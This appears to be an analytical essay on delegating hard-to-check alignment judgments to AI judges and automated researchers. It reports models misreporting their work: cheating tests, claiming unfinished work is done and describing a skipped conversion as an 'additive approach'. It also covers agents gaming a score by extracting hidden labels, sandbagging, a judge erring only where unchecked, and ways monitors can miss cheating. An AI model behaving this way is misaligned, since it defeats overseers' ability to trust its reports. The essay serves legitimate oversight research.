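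The agent's work has improved in this example, because fewer errors get through. Training on approval increases the number of missed errors only if it also teaches the agent to make new errors that look right. But even without such errors, reviewers become too confident, which is the failure that matters most for a safety assessment.

These arguments are mainly about future systems, but Bowkis and colleagues also cite measurements of current ones. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The developers reported behaviour they had caught, so these figures show that models produce misleading work but don't measure how often reviewers miss it.

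### Models that oversell their work

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, described similar behaviour in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long, difficult tasks that a program couldn't easily check. The models often skipped the hardest parts, claimed to have finished and left problems out of their reports.

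In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks concurrently. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it had not.

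He also used separate instances of the model as reviewers. They helped, but they sometimes accepted the first model's account, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the kind of cheating it had done. Their ratings could also be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs with cheating achieved less but looked better. An AI judge that relies on an author's description of its work can be misled in the same way.

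Greenblatt reported his own experience, informed by what other users had told him, rather than a controlled measurement, and he says that his choice of tasks probably made the behaviour more common. On some kinds of task he saw cheating well over half the time, but he doesn't know how far that figure applies elsewhere. He often couldn't tell whether a model was misleading him or lacked the ability to do better. He doubts that the models were sabotaging his work on purpose, and suspects that training had rewarded them for seeming to succeed.

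He also gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be much rarer within a year on tasks like his, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree, programs can't help and checking is hardly easier than doing the work. If he is right, users could see models improve on all the tasks they can check and wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

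### Testing AI judges of research

Researchers can test AI judges by planting flaws in research and seeing how well the judges spot them, as OpenAI did with code for CriticGPT. Leike recommended this in his 2024 talk because a version with a deliberate mistake should be worse than the original, but he warned that planted flaws may not resemble natural ones.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 1,858 experiment designs from published machine-learning papers. An AI pipeline added one flaw to each design, such as giving one method more tuning than its rival, and typically changed 2% of the text. AI judges compared the two versions in both orders and succeeded only if they picked the sounder one both times. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded 77.9% of the time, compared with 43% for Opus 4.6.

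The low scores are partly due to the test itself. Human reviewers estimated that only 86% of the pairs were valid, and the researchers had removed pairs that a panel of models found easy, so the judges would probably do better on ordinary proposals. But the mistakes followed a pattern, with judges sometimes preferring a flawed design because it seemed more specific, transparent or conventional. In one case, a judge gave a design credit for openly disclosing the information leak that made it flawed.

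When there is no planted flaw, researchers have to compare the AI judge's ratings with people's. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, along with the reviewers' scores for soundness. Twelve leading models tended to rate the proposals too favourably. If the reviewers and the models missed the same flaws, however, the models' ratings would count as correct.

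Even that standard is missing for choosing what to study next. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave eight models a paper's research goal and current results, and asked which direction to pursue. The models agreed with the papers' authors 45.0% to 67.5% of the time, and consistently preferred a different direction 15.0% to 36.2% of the time. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choices as correct, so a model that agrees more often isn't necessarily a better judge.

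### Checks that would be unsafe to run

Some judgments are hard to check only because the conclusive test is too dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients is the most direct test of whether it works, but it could kill them. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people.

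Developers who want an AI system to make money can train it in steps, first on a simulated trading account, then on a real one, and then on the value of a whole company. Each step gives more direct feedback at greater risk, but the company can usually survive a mistake. Developers can eventually answer even a fuzzy question, such as whether an idea for improving AI is good, by seeing whether the new model does better or worse on benchmarks.

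The direct test of whether a superintelligent system is aligned would be to build it and see whether it causes a catastrophe, but nobody could learn from a failure and try again. Safe alternatives, such as asking people whether the alignment research looks good, are unreliable when the work is hard to supervise. As a result, AI could speed up capabilities research much more than safety research.

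One reply to the note is that AI progress has so far been continuous, and the gaps between models have shrunk as companies release them more often. If each system is only slightly stronger than the last, what developers learn from one should mostly apply to the next. The note's author agrees that much depends on this. The reply would fail if a model began to hide its intentions, because developers would have seen no warning in earlier models and the new one would behave well in tests. Nobody can settle this with today's models, whose misalignment Bowkis and colleagues describe as often easy to catch.

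### Training on tasks that people can check

Developers could train AI systems on tasks that people can check and hope that the skills carry over to tasks that people can't check. For example, they could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a new test of whether another model is honest. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this training would be only as good as the existing tests. And if people can't evaluate the new test, they can't tell whether the model's skill carried over.

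The best recent evidence comes from tasks that people judge fairly well. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies were trained on prompts with checkable answers and others on open-ended requests, where a *reward model* that had learned from human preferences scored the responses. They measured mathematical ability against an answer key, and conversational ability by how often an AI judge preferred a copy's replies to those of a reference model.

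| Training | Maths problems solved | Conversation, first judge | Conversation, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | – |
| Maths problems checked by rule | 79.8% | 29.9% | 8.9% |
| Questions from many subjects checked against a key | 77.6% | 35.1% | 11.4% |
| Open-ended requests scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 21.9% |

Training on checkable problems improved conversation, but much less than training on conversation itself. More checkable data didn't close the gap, since another model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored 30.3% with the first judge. The pattern was the same in a model twice the size, and the second judge gave lower scores but ranked the models in the same order. The model trained on open-ended requests did nearly as well at mathematics without seeing an answer key.

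The result is discouraging for hard-to-supervise tasks, because the training that worked best relied on human preferences, which are wrong on those tasks. The researchers didn't test much larger models or models that reason at length before replying, so the study can't show how those would behave. The conversation scores also depend on AI judges.

In a related approach, researchers test whether a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor and outperform it, as people hope will happen when they supervise superhuman systems. In the experiments that Leike described in 2024, strong models outperformed weak supervisors on a range of language tasks, but barely did so at predicting which responses people would prefer, a task much closer to the judgments discussed here.

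*Trust Functions* (2026) reports much better results with a method that predicts which of the weak supervisor's labels are correct and trains the strong model only on those. On general knowledge, mathematics and chess puzzles, the strong models did about as well as if they had trained on the true answers. The researchers could confirm that the method worked because all three have answer keys, but they had no way to do so for a task without one. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) similarly warns that its results on measurable tasks may not extend to open-ended research.

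### Improving the supervision itself

The other remedy is to improve human judgment. Developers can choose and train reviewers more carefully, require AI agents to flag the most important decisions, or have experts give independent opinions and revise them after seeing one another's. Bowkis and colleagues think these steps would help but wouldn't be enough.

Developers can also train models to produce work that people find easier to check. In a 2024 talk, Leike described an OpenAI experiment with grade-school mathematics. One model tried to solve problems correctly, another tried to pass off wrong solutions as right, and a small model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. People had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and they became faster and more accurate as the training went on. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to judge. But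 the models that learned to write checkable solutions solved fewer problems than they could have, and the method needed problems with known answers.

Other proposals, including debate, try to break a hard judgment into smaller ones that people can make reliably, but some of the smaller judgments may be as fuzzy as the original. For example, a reviewer might have to decide how well the results of an experiment on one deliberately flawed model apply to a different system, and a mistake in that decision could invalidate the entire assessment. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

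The parts then have to be combined. In the debate about a long sum, the judge could do this by adding up the subtotals. But some parts of a safety assessment are probabilities, which may depend on each other like the ten findings above. Bowkis and colleagues say that no existing method combines such parts satisfactorily.

Researchers can at least test new methods on tasks that experts judge well and other people don't. They ask non-experts to do the task with the method's help and compare the results with the experts' verdicts. They can also use research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends, which again gives them a known answer to compare with. Leike notes that relying on experts has a limit, because at some point nobody will know more than the system being tested.

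### Leike's optimistic case and its critics

In January 2026, Leike argued in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment increasingly looks solvable. His main evidence is automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and an AI judge scores the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved greatly over six months in 2025, and models from OpenAI and Google improved around the same time. He found that simple changes to the training data could remove particular kinds of misbehaviour almost entirely.

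He also admitted that Anthropic hadn't made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite focusing its supervision research on them for much of 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks with reliable labels don't benefit from the extended reasoning that the new methods encourage.

But he doesn't think developers need to solve this before they automate alignment research. They have made progress measurable in several areas, such as how much a strong model learns from a weak supervisor, and they could write rubrics for others. The system only needs to be as good as human researchers, and people can still understand work at that level. He also says that decisions requiring research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing, take up a small fraction of researchers' time. If models lack taste, they could try many ideas, filter the results and replicate the most interesting ones.

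The filter in this plan can also misjudge ideas. If few of the ideas are valuable, most of those it accepts could be worthless, as with the critic that searched for rare security holes. Replication would remove flukes, but a result can replicate every time and still not matter. Leike's plan would therefore save a lot of labour but leave people to judge which results matter, which is the judgment they find hardest.

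A comment on the essay objects that people can't separate fuzzy judgments from the rest of research and check them on their own. A model that writes code for an experiment decides what to plot and which patterns deserve attention, so subtle errors could be anywhere in the work. Human science corrects many errors because different groups make different mistakes, but a field that relies on a few closely related models would lose much of that protection.

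Other critics question the evidence that models are becoming more aligned. Greenblatt points out that developers work to improve the measures they have, so the scores would rise even if behaviour outside the tests didn't improve as much. In his own work, he found Opus 4.5, which Leike counts as a success, much less reliable than Anthropic's description had led him to expect. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) accepts that more capable models have also become more aligned on several measures, but says the improvement hasn't kept pace with the rising stakes.

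Some of the critics are hopeful too. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Greenblatt has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could cut the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

The comment under Leike's essay also gives a reason to expect fuzzy judgment to get worse as models improve. Models learn what a good explanation looks like from the many explanations people have written of proofs, programs and charts. When models do work that no person has done, they will have no such examples, and their training will depend more on which explanations people prefer.

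## Whether verifiability is enough to justify delegation

A developer could refuse to delegate any judgment that nobody can check. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a rule of this kind, which they call "contract-first decomposition". The delegator keeps splitting a task until every part fits an available check, and has to settle on a precise way to verify the outcome before handing the task over.

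Suppose a company wants AI agents to move its customer records to a new database. No single test shows that the move went well, but programs can compare every old record with its new copy and compare the results of the company's usual searches on both databases. No program can tell whether the letter announcing the change to customers is a good one, so an employee reads it. This fits the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues, who expect people to take on the parts that need human judgment.

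Choosing the check in advance also stops an agent from setting the standard for its own work. When Claude Opus 4.5 told Greenblatt it had converted his program, the program was still using the old functions, so the existing tests passed. A test written beforehand to confirm that the program used the new functions would have failed.

### What a check on each part leaves out

Verifiability is only one of the eleven task characteristics that Tomašev and colleagues list, and some of the others can make delegation unwise even if the check is perfect. One is reversibility. If an agent emails a customer the wrong price, the customer has already received it by the time a check finds the mistake. Another is contextuality, or how much background an agent needs, some of it private. An agent could move every customer record correctly and also send a copy to a competitor, and comparing the two databases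 would not reveal the copy.

Their list of threats includes an agent that does what it was asked but also hides a backdoor in the result. A company can reduce these risks by limiting which files and networks the agent can reach, and no check on the finished work can replace those limits.

Splitting a task creates new problems. A harmful plan can consist of parts that each look innocent, so someone who sees only the parts may approve them all. If agent A delegates to agent B, and B passes some of the work to agent C, A receives B's signed statement that C's work is sound. The signature proves who vouched for the work, but A still has to trust B's ability to check it. Finer splitting also produces more requests for approval, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many start to approve them by habit. The rule therefore works best when machines can do most of the checking.

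In *DelegateEval*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule to agents that serve clients on someone's behalf. They add that completing a task does not show that the agent handled it well. For example, giving a student a complete solution to a maths problem may not make them any better at maths. They have not yet tested their proposed framework.

Tomašev and colleagues also make exceptions to the rule, so it works as a strong default. They exempt short, routine tasks that are not worth the overhead of arranging a check, and they allow a trusted delegate to take on a task that is hard to verify.

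### A score that agents learned to game

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic tried delegation on a problem chosen because it is easy to score. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the task of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct labels.

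Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23 on a set of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They ran their own experiments, shared findings on a forum, and sent predictions to a server that held the correct labels and returned only a score.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and none of the researchers had predicted them:

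- In the maths task, the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so an agent could ignore the weak teacher and pick that answer.
- In the coding task, which was to predict whether a program was correct, agents wrote tests and ran the program.
- Agents trained models from many random starting points, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation.
- Agents worked out the hidden labels by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. Learning five labels this way takes only six submissions, including the original one.

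Running a program is a good way to find out whether it works. It counts as reward hacking in this experiment because the experiment was about learning from a weak teacher, as people might have to do with work they can't test. So the agents' labels could be correct without their score measuring how well the method worked.

Limiting submissions stopped the hacks only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully. Tests on harder problems from the same field did not expose the shortcuts either, because the shortcuts worked there too. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

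To test whether the legitimate methods worked on other tasks, Wen and colleagues applied two of the best from the chat task to maths and coding, allowing changes only to the settings. One scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the best human-tuned result. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse. The researchers also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise, though they suspect this was partly because they used a simple way of getting judgments from the model.

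The score of 0.97 was easy to verify, but it poorly predicted how well the methods would work elsewhere. To judge that, people had to test the methods on new kinds of data and study how they worked. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding the agents' solutions than they would have spent devising them. This time saving supports delegating the search, provided someone inspects both the result and the method, as Anthropic recommends.

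### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner closed several of these loopholes in an August 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and following disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions, so they could not extract the labels one at a time.

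Three to five benchmarks measured each kind of misbehaviour. The score for one benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If a model behaves well 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is found by multiplying them together and taking the matching root, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero. An ordinary average would give it 53%.

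The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for giving in to users to 96% for reward hacking. For every kind of misbehaviour, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw. Some of these tests came from a different benchmark, and others were a separate part of one the agents were already optimising, such as a new set of games for power seeking. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

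The variety of benchmarks mattered a great deal. In a separate run, Chen and colleagues let a team of agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two unseen benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, making the model worse on the second. All of these scores were verifiable, but only those on the unseen benchmarks showed that the method did not address the general problem.

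The check on general ability was also weak. A method failed it only if the trained model was clearly worse than the original at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. With the number of questions used, a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points could pass, so the results rule out a collapse in these abilities but not a noticeable loss. Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

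### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety research. The ideas covered seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, and each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

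Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could try out their ideas and revise them, while the people could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck would have raised it. If 150 equally good methods each closed half the gap, and random error typically shifted a score by five percentage points, the best score would be about 63% on average. The researchers in the study also may not represent the strongest in the field, who could have more time and resources.

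In another comparison, 30 new agent runs started from a human idea and 30 others chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that agents may not need human guidance to find a method once people have defined the score. People chose the benchmarks in this study, so it did not test whether agents could choose them.

### Where the score depends on AI judges

Chen and colleagues argue that automating this work is comparatively safe because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. But several decisions in their study depended on AI models.

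| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Whether an agent's code followed the rules | Claude Opus 4.8, after reading the code |
| How much the misbehaviour fell | Fixed rules on some benchmarks, AI judges on others |
| Whether the trained model kept its general abilities | Fixed rules |
| Whether the improvement held in open-ended conversations | Claude Sonnet 4.6, as both auditor and judge |
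| Whether an agent had cheated | A monitor, with Claude Opus 4.8 reviewing the cases it flagged |

The open-ended conversations came from Petri, an automated auditing tool of the kind Leike cites. The winning methods did better than the untrained models on almost all of these audits. This is useful evidence because the agents had not optimised for the audits, though any blind spot in the judge would affect the results. The benchmark scores only partly matched the audit results. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the rankings. Those in the middle did almost as well in the audits as the winners, so the last gains in benchmark score added little safety, though with so few methods this could be chance.

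In other experiments, Petri was the only measure of safety that the agents optimised. In one of these, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Chen and colleagues caution that they measured only the ten failures they were trying to fix. The score is repeatable, but anyone who relies on it also has to trust the AI judge behind it.

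Petri runs on a larger open-weight model also show how much a score's reliability depends on researchers foreseeing how it could be gamed. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.0, more than double the best accepted score of 21.6. It reduced nearly every kind of misbehaviour further, but an additional check rejected it because it also refused more harmless requests. The researchers had added that check because refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safe. They had no check for the hacks in the weak-to-strong study because they had not foreseen them.

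The search for cheating found 39 cases among 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score. Others copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research and reviewed the suspicious cases, so the 2.4% includes only cheating that it and the monitor recognised. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

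### From checked verdicts to unchecked ones

Users who can't check everything may check some of a judge's verdicts and trust the rest. How much they learn depends on how a misaligned judge would behave. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance a judge is misaligned, then checks 1,000 verdicts and finds them all correct. For simplicity, assume an honest judge would always get them right.

If a misaligned judge errs on 1% of its verdicts everywhere, its chance of getting 1,000 right is 0.99^1000, or about 0.0043%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the judge is misaligned is now

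(0.1 × 0.000043) / (0.1 × 0.000043 + 0.9 × 1),

or about 0.0005%. But if a misaligned judge errs only where nobody checks, it would produce the same perfect record as an honest judge. The user has learned nothing about its alignment, and the chance is still 10%.

In an intermediate case, a judge might try to err only on unchecked verdicts but mistake one checked verdict in ten for an unchecked one. If it errs on 1% of the verdicts it thinks nobody will check, it errs on 0.1% of the checked ones.

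| How a misaligned judge behaves | Its chance of 1,000 correct checked verdicts | Chance that the judge is misaligned, given that record |
|---|---|---|
| Errs on 1% of verdicts everywhere | 0.0043% | 0.0005% |
| Errs on 1% of verdicts it thinks are unchecked, and is wrong about one checked verdict in ten | 37% | 3.9% |
| Errs only on unchecked verdicts | 100% | 10% |

In the middle case, 10,000 correct verdicts would bring the chance that the judge is misaligned down to about 0.0005%. In the last case, no number of correct verdicts would lower it. If a user thinks a misaligned judge is equally likely to err everywhere or only where nobody checks, the chance ends up at about 5%, and further checking can't reduce it.

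The calculation also overstates how much the checks reveal, because it assumes that an honest judge never errs. If an honest judge also erred 1% of the time, it would be no more likely to have a clean record than a misaligned judge that errs at that rate everywhere, and the chance would stay at 10%. Checking helps to identify a misaligned judge only if its errors on checked verdicts differ from an honest judge's in number or kind.

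Random audits make it harder for an AI judge to tell which verdicts will be checked, but only among verdicts that someone could check. If a judge grades maths problems with known answers and also assesses whether AI systems are safe, an auditor can check only the maths grades. The two tasks look nothing alike, so the judge could behave differently on the safety assessments without having to detect an audit. Models may be capable of this, since Tomašev and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which models underperformed on purpose or recognised that they were being evaluated.

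An honest judge's skill may also fail to transfer from one kind of task to another. Anthropic hopes that a weak-to-strong method that works across many fields could be used to train agents to evaluate fuzzier work, such as how well a model plans a research project. The best method in its study scored 0.97 on chat but only 0.47 on coding. The researchers noticed the drop because the coding task had correct answers, and they would have missed the same drop on a fuzzy task.

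### Whether full verification makes the judge unnecessary

A sceptic might object that a rule based on verification leaves nothing for an AI judge to do. The judge's verdict is redundant when a full check exists, and the rule doesn't allow relying on it when there is no check.

A model's bare verdict adds little when people can easily check the answer themselves. For example, nobody needs a model's opinion on whether a patch will pass a test suite that takes a minute to run. But much of the work of verification comes before the check, such as writing the tests, finding the input that crashes the program, or stating a theorem formally and proving it. AI can do all of these, and a person can often check the result with much less effort than it took to produce, although people dispute how far this holds for subtle flaws.

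A check that an AI wrote needs checking too, because a misaligned model could write tests designed to miss a particular flaw. People can do some of this mechanically, by confirming that the tests accept a program they already know is correct and reject copies with planted faults. They can also ask another model to write an incorrect program that passes, which would show a gap in the tests.

An AI judge can also decide what people should check first. If they accept nothing without a check, a poor ranking wastes their time and can keep them from finding a good answer, but it doesn't let a wrong one through. In the August study, a model had to approve each method's code before training began. If that model had been misaligned, it could have rejected the most promising methods. The agents would then have reported a lower score, and every check on the approved methods would still have passed.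 Verification before acceptance therefore doesn't protect against false rejects, which matter when the rejected work would have made AI systems safer.

### Trust without checking

People often rely on judgments they can't check. Most patients can't verify a surgeon's decision to operate, nor can most clients verify a lawyer's advice to settle a case. Patients and clients rely instead on the professional's track record, on what the professional stands to lose by being wrong, and on a belief that the professional wants roughly what they want. Verifiability is therefore not strictly necessary for delegation between people, but these grounds for trust apply only partly to AI.

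A track record is the easiest basis for trust to carry over from human experts to AI. Developers can run a model on thousands of cases, and the results apply to every identical copy, whereas one surgeon's record is little evidence of another's skill. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents with good reputations more authority and less supervision. They also warn that an agent could build up its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, so they propose separate credentials for particular skills. A credential for translating legal documents would then not count as evidence that an agent can draft them. Separate credentials don't help against an agent that errs only where nobody checks. And while surgeons find out whether most of their patients recover, nobody can build up a record on questions whose answers never become known.

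Incentives carry over less well to AI agents. In the scheme that Tomašev and colleagues propose, an agent puts down a deposit before starting work and can lose it if the client successfully challenges the result. If someone discovers an error later, the agent's reputation suffers. The money would usually come from the company or person running the agent, which gives them a good reason to test it. It is less clear that the risk of a loss would influence the model itself, particularly if it were misaligned and cared more about one outcome than about future work. The penalties also depend on someone eventually verifying the work and finding the error.

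Only one of the three grounds, shared aims, could support trust in a judgment that nobody will check. People infer shared aims from long acquaintance, a common background, and how someone behaves when honesty puts them at a disadvantage. A model's statement that it shares its users' aims is much weaker evidence, because developers train models to produce statements that people like.

Developers do have some evidence about models that nobody has about other people. They can rerun the same case with one detail changed, as Gupta and colleagues did when they told judges what their scores would lead to. They can also read a model's written reasoning and examine its internal activity, though Tomašev and colleagues caution that the reasoning doesn't always reflect what happens inside the model. The August study shows that training can reduce misbehaviour that researchers know how to measure. But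 Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. A hidden aim that appears only in a more capable model could be such a failure.

A user should demand more of this evidence when a wrong judgment could do more damage or when no one could undo the damage.

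If an uncheckable judgment is kept away from AI, a person has to make it. That person's judgment can't be checked either, and people are systematically wrong on some of these questions. If the AI is unlikely to be misaligned and human experts are often wrong, delegation may still be the better choice. A middle course is to ask several people and several different models for their reasons as well as their verdicts, and leave the decision with the people. They might learn from an argument they hadn't considered, but they could also be persuaded by a bad one, and they have no reliable way to tell which has happened.
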